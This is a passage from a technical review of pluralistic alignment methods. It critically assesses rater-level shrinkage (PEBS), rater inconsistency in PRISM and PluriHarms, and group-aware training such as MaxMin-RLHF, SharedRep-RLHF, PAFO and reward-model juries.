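Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, gave five small open models every combination of up to nine annotator traits. Agreement with annotators was usually highest with one to three traits and lower with the full set. On toxicity, telling one model the annotator's sexual orientation and politics raised its agreement score from 0.28 to 0.32, where 1 is perfect. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no traits. The comparison somewhat favours small sets of traits, because the paper reports the best result for each set size, and eight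 traits give 56 possible sets of three but only one set of eight.

It is unclear whether models systematically represent some groups worse than others. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found that models agreed with annotators of different races, genders and education levels at nearly the same rate. Agreement depended far more on how much people disagreed about the text. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also finds fairly similar error rates across groups, with none of 21 tests significant after correction. But *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that on most of its content-moderation datasets, models were least similar to men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa. The first two studies could easily have missed such a gap, because Brown and colleagues put all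 non-white annotators in one category and the second study excluded groups with fewer than 30 annotations.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) explains when a stand-in is likely to help. One person's guess about a group is noisy, while a language model draws on the views of many people, so a single model can match a small crowd. Real people remain better when the group is cohesive and the model's picture of it comes mostly from stereotypes. A developer can generate 10,000 simulated labels for almost nothing, but they all share the model's bias, and adding them to n would raise Z without adding evidence from the group. It is safer to treat the simulated labels as a prediction and measure its error with the group's real labels, as described earlier.

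### Answers without a settled preference

All these calculations assume that a label reflects something stable about the person who gave it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

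Their most vivid evidence comes from accidental repeats in PRISM. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 683 cases, the same person rated near-identical items twice, and 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers examined 44 exact repeats with such gaps and judged that 25 reflected no real preference, mostly because there was nothing in the content to have a preference about.

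The paper also states that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on more than half of similar pairs, but the 20% estimate is more credible. The higher figure seems to come from a different count, of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. PRISM's 8,011 conversations, each with up to four opening responses, contain up to 48,000 pairs of different responses to the same prompt. If those are the pairs counted, participants gave different scores because they liked one response better, which is what the researchers had asked them to judge.

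In PluriHarms, people's harm ratings varied with the wording of the prompt. One rater gave a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Careless or empty answers add noise and also make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a quarter of all labels are coin flips. A group that truly prefers the cautious response 90% of the time will appear to prefer it 80% of the time, and the population's 60% will appear as 57.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 22.5, and collecting more labels does not restore it. The apparent τ² falls from 0.01 to 0.0056, k rises from 23 to 42, and Z for 12 labels drops from 0.34 to 0.22. If only one group's labels are affected, perhaps because its instructions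 were badly translated, that group will look more evenly divided than it is. A developer who has estimated the share of coin flips from repeated questions can recover the group's true rate: (0.80 − 0.125)/0.75 = 0.90.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Removing inconsistent raters can change whose views count. Ghafouri and colleagues scored each PluriHarms rater by how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of their own ratings. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half would produce a stricter safety filter.

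The paper treats the lenient raters as less reliable, but a high inconsistency score has another plausible explanation. The score compares ratings of different prompts, which Li and colleagues wrote to range from benign to harmful. Someone who rates a request for help avoiding self-harm at 5 and a request for methods of self-harm at 95 gets a high score, while someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 gets a low one. The filter may therefore remove people who distinguish benign requests from harmful ones.

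Filtering out the inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on about 11% of prompts. The appendix reports 17 changes among the 150 prompts when only consistent raters vote and 11 when only inconsistent ones do. The abstract's figure of 18.6% seems to add the two (28 of 150, or 18.7%). Many of the prompts whose verdict changed were probably close calls, since the dataset favours borderline cases.

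Demographic traits, ideology and personality explained almost none of the differences in raters' inconsistency. This suggests that filtering out inconsistent raters would not remove one group far more often than another, which is mildly reassuring for small groups. With 97 raters, however, the analysis could not rule out a moderate difference for a group with few members.

Disagreement is often legitimate in preference data too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in which more than 30% of examples had some disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Xu, Santosh and Plank ask dataset builders to release every annotator's label. HelpSteer2's makers later did this for their ratings, but without annotator identities.

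Consistency checks also miss annotators who understand the question differently. If one group takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may answer consistently. The hierarchical model will show a real difference between the groups, but part of it will come from how they read the instructions. Interviewing a few annotators from each group, or asking about information and comfort separately, would reveal this.

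Repeating questions is cheap by comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would add $250. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per person to measure individual consistency. That suits annotators who label thousands of items but would nearly double the work of a typical PRISM participant. In a short session, a developer could repeat two or three items per person and estimate consistency for the group as a whole, using 150 repeated answers if fifty people each repeated three items.

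## An experiment in shrinking rater-level corrections to a reward model

People use rating scales differently. One PRISM participant may give most responses about 80 out of 100, while another, who likes the same responses, gives them about 50. Raj's 2026 method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), estimates these habits for each rater and pulls the estimates toward the average rater's. Raj's paper reports the closest test yet of a credibility weight on a reward model, but it is a single-author workshop paper, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

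### How PEBS corrects the scores

PEBS starts from an ordinary reward model. Raj fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on PRISM's pooled preference pairs. For people outside the training data, it identified the preferred response 64% of the time. PEBS leaves this model unchanged and adds a correction for each rater:

1. Fit a straight line from the model's scores to the rater's own ratings, so that rating = slope × score + offset + noise.
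2. Calculate the sampling variance of the slope, V = σ²/(n × variance of the scores), where n is the rater's number of ratings and σ² is the variance of the noise.
3. Estimate τ², the variance of the true slopes between raters. This is the variance of the fitted slopes minus the average V, or zero if the result is negative.
4. Compute the weight ω = τ²/(τ² + V).
5. Set the rater's slope to ω × (own slope) + (1 − ω) × (average slope), where the average gives more weight to precisely measured slopes.

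The offset gets its own τ², V and ω in the same way. On PRISM, Raj estimates that true offsets have a variance of 115.7 (a standard deviation of about 11 points) and that σ is 23.5. If the offset is the rater's average rating, then V = σ²/n and the constant k is σ²/τ² = 552/115.7, or about 4.8 ratings. A rater with six ratings, the minimum in the test, gets a weight of 0.56. If those six ratings average 20 points above the average rater's, PEBS raises its predictions for that person by about 11 points. The rater with the most ratings, 144, gets a weight of 0.97. Slopes are harder to measure, so their weight is only about 0.2 for the raters with the least data.

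Each quantity has a counterpart in Bühlmann's formula.

| Bühlmann | PEBS |
| --- | --- |
| One group of policyholders | One rater |
| The group's average, x̄ | The rater's fitted slope or offset |
| The population mean, μ | The average slope or offset across raters |
| Between-group variance, τ² | Variance of true slopes or offsets between raters |
| Sampling variance, V = σ²/n | σ²/(n × variance of the scores) for slopes, σ²/n for offsets |
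| Credibility factor, Z | Weight, ω |

For a slope, n in n/(n + k) becomes the number of ratings times the variance of the scores. A rater who has seen only responses with similar scores therefore provides little information about the slope, however many they rated.

Actuaries already had a two-weight version for groups whose claims follow a trend. *Credibility in the Regression Case Revisited* (Bühlmann and Gisler, 1997) gave the slope and the offset separate weights of the same form as Raj's. This works if the offset is the height of the line at the middle of the data. An older method measured the offset at time zero and could produce absurd results. In one of the paper's examples, the overall slope was 10 and the group's own slope was 7, but the older method gave a blended slope of 3.7. Measuring the offset at the middle gave 8.8.

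The match with Bühlmann also shows that the experiment is limited to shrinking corrections for individual raters. If someone from a small group has given few ratings, PEBS pulls that person's correction toward the average of all raters, without using the group's own average.

### Results on PRISM

Raj hid a fifth of each rater's ratings at a time and predicted them from the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error in points on the 100-point scale for 1,394 raters.

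| Correction | Error | Change from the pooled correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| Pooled: one slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | |
| Separate fit for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Fitting each rater separately provides most of the improvement, and shrinkage adds 0.4 points. The remaining error is large, and only part of it is noise in the ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues report that when PRISM participants rated near-identical items twice, the difference between the two ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points. That implies noise of about 11 points in a single rating, which would account for about a fifth of PEBS's squared error. Most of the rest probably comes from individual preferences that the reward model doesn't capture.

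The gain also depends on how Raj split the data. Random splits can put responses from the same conversation in both the fitting and the test data. When Raj held out whole conversations for testing, the gain fell to 5.88%. Fitting on each rater's earlier ratings and testing on later ones gave a gain of 7.55%.

Shrinkage matters more when ratings are scarce. Without it, a rater needed 20 ratings before a separate fit matched the pooled correction. PEBS beat the pooled correction from five ratings onward, but was worse at three. Raj attributes the worse result at three to the tradeoff between bias and variance. But with the right variances, Bühlmann's blend would be at least as accurate as complete pooling, on average, so the estimated variances were probably wrong for such small samples. Raj recommends using the pooled correction until a rater has given five ratings.

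Raj also proves that estimating τ² adds little error when there are many raters. For J raters, the expected squared error of PEBS's slopes is at most (1 + c/J) times that of a version that uses the true τ², plus a term that shrinks exponentially as J grows. The constant c is at most (64/3)(1 + M)², where M is the largest ratio of V to τ² for any rater. On PRISM, M is about 4, so c could be as high as 533, and the bound allows 38% extra error. In Raj's simulations, the extra error was about 0.2%.

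For ten subgroups with the same M, the bound would allow more than 50 times the ideal error. The theorem also assumes that the average slope is known and that τ² comes from a separate set of raters, whereas PEBS estimates both from the same people.

### Other datasets and a failed forecast

On PluriHarms, PEBS reduced error by 9.66%. Each rater judged 150 prompts, so the weights are presumably close to 1 and shrinkage barely changes the corrections. On OASST2, a public dataset of conversations, the reduction was only 1.21% when Raj grouped the ratings by author.

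On PluriHarms, correcting only the slope or only the offset made predictions worse than the pooled correction, which is puzzling because correcting both helped. The fault that Bühlmann and Gisler described could cause this. If the offset is measured far from the middle of the data, changing it without the slope moves the line away from the ratings. But Raj writes that the code centres the scores for each rater, which should prevent the problem.

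Raj also gives a formula for forecasting the gain using a small pilot. The offsets are predicted to reduce squared error by the average of τ² × Z over raters. This follows from Bühlmann's result, because complete pooling has an expected squared error of τ² and the best blend has (1 − Z)τ². The slopes add a similar term, multiplied by the variance of the scores.

| Dataset | Predicted gain | Observed gain |
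| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 8.43% | 8.58% |
| PluriHarms | 8.81% | 8.64% |
| OASST2 | 8.37% | 8.33% |
| SHP (Reddit posts, grouped by forum) | 8.00% | 8.00% |
| MultiPref | 17.96% | 0.47% |

As Raj notes, the SHP match is uninformative because SHP's groups are so large that all the weights are close to 1. The OASST2 row uses different scores and a different test from the one that gave 1.21%, so the choice of test changed the gain on the same dataset by a factor of seven.

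The forecast for MultiPref failed badly. MultiPref's annotators compare two responses on a five-point scale, and Raj concludes that such answers violate the formula's assumption of normally distributed ratings. Raj calls the gap between the forecast and the result a correct warning that the model doesn't fit, but a developer would see that gap only after running the full method. From the pilot alone, the developer would have expected an 18% gain. MultiPref is also the most similar of the five datasets to the labels developers use to train reward models.

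### What the offsets contribute

Raj tested the parts of the correction separately on PRISM. Offsets alone reduced error by 7.46%, and slopes alone by 0.74%. The offset gain remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the responses. Most of the 8.58% reduction therefore comes from learning how generous each rater is, which helps predict ratings but not which responses a person prefers.

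A rater's offset cancels when that rater compares two responses, so a correction with a positive slope doesn't change their order. Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM, where the model ranked the preferred response higher 68.34% of the time with either correction. (One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope.) Suppose a reward model scores the answer without information about the Pell Grant higher. PEBS may estimate that a low-income student rates everything ten points lower than average, but the corrected model will still score that answer higher for this student.

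Offsets do matter when a developer compares responses that different people rated. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. It used a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which treats the log-odds of giving one rating instead of the next lower one as the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, adjusted for the criterion and how the rater uses the scale. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe.

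The ranking of the sources changed after the correction. Some of the change was unrelated to rater severity, because one model trained with human feedback overtook a rival as soon as the researchers replaced raw averages with a model of the rating scale. Adding the rater terms changed the ranking further. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted each source separately, so comparing the sources requires assuming that the raters were about equally severe toward all of them.

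### Gains in pairwise loss and after retraining

PEBS can change the gap between two responses' scores but not their order. Raj reports that the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%. The median change was near zero, so a minority of pairs accounted for the improvement. The slopes explain it better than the raters with unusual offsets whom Raj credits, because an offset cancels from this loss whenever both responses have the same rater.

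Suppose the model prefers the wrong response by a gap of 3, giving a loss of 3.05. Halving the slope reduces the loss to 1.70. If the model prefers the right response by the same gap, halving the slope raises the loss only from 0.05 to 0.20. A lower slope makes the predictions less confident, which helps with raters whose choices the model often gets wrong. Some of the gain may not require individual slopes. Raj's pooled slope was chosen to predict ratings, so a single slope chosen to minimise the pairwise loss would be a fairer comparison.

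Raj also trained a language model by reinforcement learning with and without the correction. Training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had drifted a certain distance from its starting point, and training with PEBS did not. For a single rater, multiplying the reward by a positive slope and adding an offset doesn't change which language model is best at a given amount of drift. The difference must therefore come from how strongly each run optimized for reward, or from the correction giving some prompts more influence than others. Rescaling the uncorrected reward to match the strength of optimization in the PEBS run would help separate these explanations.

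The largest reported gains came from relabelling. Raj used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs, then trained new models on them with DPO. Accuracy on held-out people rose by 12.9 percentage points for a Mistral model, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 points for a Llama model in one run. But for two responses rated by the same person, corrected and uncorrected scores give the same label, so relabelling with the original reward model should produce nearly the same training data. The held-out people also contributed no training ratings, so they had no personal corrections. The gain may come from replacing inconsistent human labels with a model's more consistent ones. Without a run that relabels with uncorrected scores, the gain isn't evidence for shrinkage.

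### Failures on some base models

Whether PEBS reduces error also depends on the reward model it corrects. In one set of tests, Raj used HelpSteer2, which has no annotator identities, and treated five rated qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were raters. Raj trained several models to predict coherence and then applied the correction. Error on coherence fell by 42% for Phi-3-medium but rose by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. It fell by 20% for Mistral-Small, but the interval included zero.

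The two models that failed gave nearly the same coherence score to every response. A line fitted to scores with so little spread has a very unstable slope. The weight should allow for this through V, but evidently it did not.

When Raj trained the same four models to predict verbosity instead, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42–43% for each model. Such similar reductions suggest that the correction mostly shifted predictions towards the usual level of coherence ratings, which is again an offset. PEBS increased the error on verbosity itself by 33–84%.

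These tests concern qualities of responses rather than differences between people. The results were more stable with real raters. Raj tried three reward models on both PRISM and PluriHarms, and PEBS reduced error in all six combinations.

### Which raters lose, and whether their traits predict it

PEBS made predictions worse than the pooled correction for 392 of the 1,394 PRISM raters, or 28.1%. Raj describes this as the usual drawback of shrinkage, which affects people with truly extreme habits. But although shrinkage gives these people worse predictions than their own separate fits would, it usually gives them better predictions than the pooled correction, because any movement toward their own ratings is an improvement.

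The people who lose relative to complete pooling are mostly ordinary raters whose few ratings happened to look unusual. If a rater's true offset is d points from the average, blending has a higher expected squared error than complete pooling when

d² < ZV/(2 − Z).

With Raj's estimates for the offsets, a rater with 20 ratings is worse off if d is below about 4.3 points. If true offsets follow a normal distribution, 31% of raters with 20 ratings are worse off, as are 24% of those with 40. The observed 28.1% is therefore about what the theory predicts even if no extreme rater lost out. Raters whose unusual habits PEBS understates are more likely to be among the 22.7% for whom a separate fit did at least as well as PEBS. Raj recommends checking the results for minority raters where extreme cases matter, and the comparison with a separate fit is the one to use for that check.

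To see whether recorded traits could replace individual corrections, Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency were related to the slopes and offsets. After correcting for the number of tests, only gender and the offset were significantly related, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. If the raters were half men and half women, the average offsets for men and women would differ by about three points on the 100-point scale. Pulling each rater toward the average for their gender, instead of the overall average, would change few predictions by much.

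With 1,394 raters, the test would probably have detected any trait that explained more than one or two percent. But it measures how generously raters score and how they use the scale, so it can't show whether the groups prefer different responses. Two groups could have identical slopes and offsets and still disagree about every answer on abortion.

### Rival methods

To change which response wins, a method must do more than rescale one shared score. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read a person's past choices, describe what that person seems to want, and score new responses against criteria based on the description. In Raj's comparison, with whole conversations held out, P-GenRM reduced rating error by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS, but it required much more computation.

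An ordinary Bradley–Terry model picked the preferred response 63.3% of the time on a version of PRISM filtered to favour people whose preferences are easier to personalise. P-GenRM reached 65.3%, and 68.1% when it combined the average of 16 scores based on the person's own history with the average of 8 based on similar people. Scores based on similar people alone reached 57.7%. The combined method gives the two averages equal weight, however much history a person has. With a credibility weight, it would rely on similar people for a newcomer and phase out their influence as the newcomer's labels accumulated.

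Other methods apply shrinkage or a scale directly to pairwise choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) starts with a prior on how much a person values each of several reward scores, then updates it from that person's comparisons. The prior gives every reward the same expected weight, so someone with few labels gets an even mix of the rewards instead of the population's usual mix. Simpler models assume that each annotator is equally consistent on every topic, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* identifies as a limitation. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) relax this assumption in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* by letting the slope depend on context.

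The closest pairwise equivalent of PEBS gives less encouraging results. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's preferences into a shared part and a personal part. A squared penalty shrinks the personal part toward zero, much like a normal prior. Unlike an offset in PEBS, the personal part can reverse the order of two responses.

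On Community Alignment, removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, although the typical person in the test had 225 preference pairs. Weakening the penalty didn't help, and neither did looking only at the people with the most data. The personal parts had no reliable benefit on PRISM either. For new people with five labels each, adding a personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

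The method can detect strong differences. When the researchers planted opposite preferences for two groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker differences, or ones that depend on the topic. P-GenRM's better results may be due to its filtered data and its ability to adapt the criteria to each prompt.

Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the public code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The code put brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected responses, so a model could identify them by their punctuation. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

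## Experiments with training methods built for several groups

PEBS adjusts the scores of a finished reward model, one rater at a time. Most pluralistic alignment methods change the training itself.

Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) summarises three aims for such systems that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. An Overton system, named after the Overton window, the range of views the public finds acceptable, covers the reasonable views in a single answer. A steerable system expresses whichever view the user or operator selects. A distributional system expresses each view about as often as people hold it. On the college-aid question, an Overton chatbot would mention the Pell Grant alongside other information, a steerable one would mention it to low-income students, and a distributional one would mention it in about 24% of its answers, to match the labels.

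A few labels may be enough for the first aim, since the developer only needs to learn that some people want the grant information. Steering depends most on how the developer blends scarce labels, because it requires a good estimate of the group's preferences on each topic. For a distributional system, the developer also needs to know the group's share of the population.

### How the methods share data

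The main difference between the methods is what they learn from everyone's labels and what they learn from the group's own.

| Approach | Learned from everyone | Learned from the group or person | Pull toward the wider estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate reward models | Nothing | The whole reward model | None |
| Shared features | The features | The weight on each feature | None, unless the developer adds a penalty |
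| Learned clusters | A reward model for each cluster | Which cluster a person belongs to | Complete within a cluster, none between clusters |
| User embeddings (a short list of numbers for each person) | How the embedding affects scores | The embedding | Sometimes, through a prior |
| Fine-tuning a common model | The starting point | The change from it | Depends on how long and hard the developer trains |

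The table omits robust objectives, which train for whichever group does worst, because they change how much each group counts rather than how the developer estimates that group's view. A developer can combine one with any of these approaches.

### MaxMin-RLHF and group-robust training

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model to each group and then train one language model to maximise

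(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (drift from the starting model).

At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, and updates the language model toward that group's preferences. *MPO* (2025) points out that this lowest score is the minimum of a weighted sum of the groups' rewards over all possible weights. In the earlier notation, the algorithm sets the shares s itself and gives the whole share to the worst-off group. As with any worst-off rule, which group it picks depends on where zero is set on each group's scores.

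If nobody recorded the groups, the method clusters the annotators by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the models, and repeating. Each person belongs entirely to one cluster, however few labels they gave. If two clusters have opposite preferences and people follow their own cluster's preference 70% of the time, someone with five labels would join the wrong cluster about one time in six.

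In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two groups. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices 70% of the time when the groups were the same size, 49% when the majority was twice as large, and 42% when it was ten times as large. The last figure is worse than guessing because the model had learned the majority's opposing preferences.

The evidence for MaxMin, the proposed remedy, is weaker. Judged by the minority's preferences, MaxMin's answers beat the starting model's 56–60% of the time on three datasets, compared with 45–46% for single-reward training when the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one. But MaxMin appears to have had equal numbers of annotators from the two groups. Single-reward training on equal groups won 52–54% of the time, which leaves MaxMin an advantage of two to eight points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error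 of about seven points. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how MaxMin performs when a group's labels are scarce.

Another method from 2024, group robust preference optimisation, minimises the training loss of the group with the highest loss, as Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. A group's loss can be high because the model fits its preferences poorly or because its members disagree with one another. The lowest possible loss per label is 0.69 for a group that splits evenly on every comparison and 0.33 for one that splits 90 to 10. The method could therefore keep favouring the evenly split group even after the model predicts that group's choices as well as any model could.

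### SharedRep-RLHF

Because MaxMin fits each group alone, it has the usual problem of no pooling. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, try to fix this by building every group's reward from the same K features:

score for group g = w₁ × feature 1 + … + w_K × feature K.

The weights are at least zero, add up to 1, and differ between groups. The method also learns the features, using all the labels. If one group wants short film reviews and another wants short, positive ones, the method can use the majority's labels to learn what "short" means for both. It then trains the language model for the worst-off group, as MaxMin does.

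The researchers simulated both groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted short text, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to a positive tone and 30% to brevity. For school mathematics, both groups gave 20% of the weight to correctness. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to a Socratic style that uses guiding questions. The experiments used small models, GPT-2 for the reviews and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a GPT-2 reward model for the mathematics.

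The table gives the minority's average score. A language model trained on the true rewards reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
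| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

On reviews, SharedRep closed a little under half of MaxMin's shortfall at a 1% share, and its advantage had roughly halved by the time the share reached 20%. On mathematics, it was well ahead of MaxMin at shares up to 10% but behind at 15% and 20%. The tradeoff between bias and variance often produces this pattern.

But the mathematics results are erratic. MaxMin did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and SharedRep's score mostly fell as the minority supplied more data. The published error margins of 0.002 to 0.004 probably don't account for variation between training runs, so the exact point where one method overtakes the other could be due to chance.

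The simulated labels were also easier to learn from than real ones because they had none of the inconsistency of human choices. The response with the higher true score always won, according to the extended version of *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025). IMDb's training set has 25,000 reviews, so a 1% minority would have about 250 labels if each review supplied one pair. Neither experiment tests a group with a dozen noisy labels.

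### Why the error bound can't hold for every group

Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error in each group's estimated reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of labels from all groups. The corresponding bound for MaxMin counts only the group's own labels. If the new bound were right, the majority's labels could make up for almost any shortage in the minority's.

A group with no labels is a counterexample. Its weights don't appear in the training loss, so the fit could give it any weights, however large N is. A joint fit limits the squared error averaged over all the labels, but a group that supplies only 1% of the labels could have a squared error 100 times that average.

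The shared features don't restrict the estimates in either experiment, because there were only two groups and at least as many features (two for reviews and 16 for mathematics). One feature could therefore be the majority's entire reward and another the minority's. In the linear model that the researchers analyse, the best joint fit is then the same as two separate fits. SharedRep's advantage must come from something else, most likely the training process. Training on the majority's labels changes the shared layer, which also changes the minority's scores, and stopping after a limited number of steps leaves the two groups' scores partly blended.

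With 20 groups and three features, the structure would be a real restriction, but a developer would still have to estimate each group's weights from that group's own labels. Suppose the developer knows two features exactly, and moving all the weight from one to the other changes the score gap by 2. If the group's choices are close to evenly split, 12 labels give an estimate of the weight, which lies between 0 and 1, with a standard error of 0.29.

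A credibility factor would help here. If the true weights vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.2, then τ² is 0.04, V is 0.083, and Z is 0.32. SharedRep doesn't penalize each group's distance from the average weight, but the developer could add such a penalty and get about the same result as with a credibility factor. The penalty would be like the one on group offsets in the hierarchical model.

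The algorithm subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each group's average reward. But the allowance depends on N, so it is the same for a group with 12 labels as for one with 12,000, and it can't affect which group the algorithm treats as worst off.

Another theorem gives a minimum advantage for SharedRep's reward estimates over MaxMin's. It assumes that every reward function the method could choose separates the responses to at least one prompt by some minimum gap. But the set of functions, as defined, includes one that gives every response a score of zero, so the minimum gap is zero and the theorem guarantees no advantage.

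The researchers also calculate how many labels it takes to identify the worst-off group. The number depends on Δ, the smallest difference in entropy between the worst-off group and any other. Entropy here measures how evenly a group's ideal model would spread its answers. The number of labels can grow with the fourth power of 1/Δ, so halving Δ could take 16 times as many. The calculation assumes that the worst-off group always has the highest entropy, which again requires a suitable zero point. For example, if one group scores two responses 5 and 5 and another scores them 0 and 1, the second group is worse off whichever response the model gives, but the first has the higher entropy.

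### PAFO and personalised reward models

*PAFO* aims to help minority users without making anyone else worse off. It trains one model on everyone's preference labels and a specialist on the minority's, then combines them in a third model, the student. For each training pair, the student learns to match the preference probability from the model for that user's group, and also learns from the actual label. Developers need the group labels only for training. In use, the system relies on a user embedding and examples of responses the user liked before.

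Personal-LLM has 100 simulated users, whose preferences are mixtures of ten existing reward models. The minority is the 15 users whose preferences had the least support among the others. DSP has 500 simulated users who each prefer one of five styles, and three of the styles have only 5% of the users each. All the models were built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The percentages below show how often each model picked the response that the user preferred.

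| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model for everyone | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| Reward model with user embeddings | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| The same, with extra weight on the minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
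| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

PAFO outperformed the user-embedding model for both groups on both datasets. Its lead over simple reweighting is less certain. On Personal-LLM, the minority's test set has 300 pairs, so the gap between 73.3% and 75.0% is five pairs. The reweighting was also mild, with weights of 1.1 to 1.3. A minority with 15% of the labels would need a weight of about 5.7 to count as much as the majority.

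For the minority, PAFO kept only about 30–40% of the specialist's gain over the model with user embeddings. A developer who knows each user's group could send minority users to the specialist and everyone else to the general model, which would give 86.7% and 89.3% respectively on Personal-LLM. PAFO is therefore useful mainly when the developer doesn't know which group a user belongs to.

Variational preference learning is closer to hierarchical Bayes. It infers a probability distribution over a person's embedding from their labels, and a prior pulls the estimates for people with few labels toward typical values. Here it did slightly worse for minorities than a single reward model. This may be because minority users are far from the typical values, which is when blending can do harm, but poor training could also explain it.

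Each minority user had 20 training labels, and the minorities had about 300 labels in one dataset and 1,500 in the other. A minority of one or two people would give the specialist far fewer labels to learn from, and PAFO has no rule for relying less on the specialist in that case.

### Reward bases and juries

Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), a method from 2025, applies the shared-feature idea to individuals. It learns a few basic reward functions from everyone's data and describes each person by their weights on those functions. Freedman cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons are enough to infer a new person's weights. However, when Eldagla and colleagues ran tests on real annotators, a personal component fitted to five labels made predictions worse, which is a reason for caution.

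Freedman's own method keeps the basic reward functions fixed and fits weights for new people as values change over time. Each person's reward model ranks the possible responses, and a jury of these models votes. Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who put different weights on six moral values, such as care and authority. With 20 comparisons per person, the fitted models ordered 86–91% of response pairs the same way as the person's true weights. But the basic functions and each response's ratings on them were known exactly, so this result tests only the fitting of the weights.

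The fit includes a penalty that pulls each juror's weights toward zero, or indifference, rather than toward the average person's weights. As Freedman notes, multiplying all of a juror's weights by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged. A juror with only three labels may therefore have small, noisy weights and still cast a full vote. Pulling the weights toward the group's or population's average would make that vote more reliable.

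The developer sets each group's influence openly, through the number of jury seats and the voting rule. On two of three test questions, a jury drawn from all three centuries usually chose one answer under plurality or instant-runoff voting and another under Borda count or Copeland's method, which counts pairwise wins. Giving a small group more seats doesn't add new views, however. If a group has two annotators and ten seats, each annotator's view fills five of them.

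Freedman also considers using a group's data from earlier rounds. If values drift by at most δ per round of data collection, using the last ω rounds adds a staleness error of up to (ω − 1)δ/2 but reduces sampling error by enlarging the jury. A small group would usually need a longer window than a large one because its sampling error is larger, which is also why it needs a lower Z.

### Ensembles and estimates of disagreement

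Some methods don't require a record of who gave each label. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each one a weight. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer A. A developer could show answers from all the language models trained with these reward models, let users pick one model, or sample among them in proportion to their weights. These options roughly cover the three aims.

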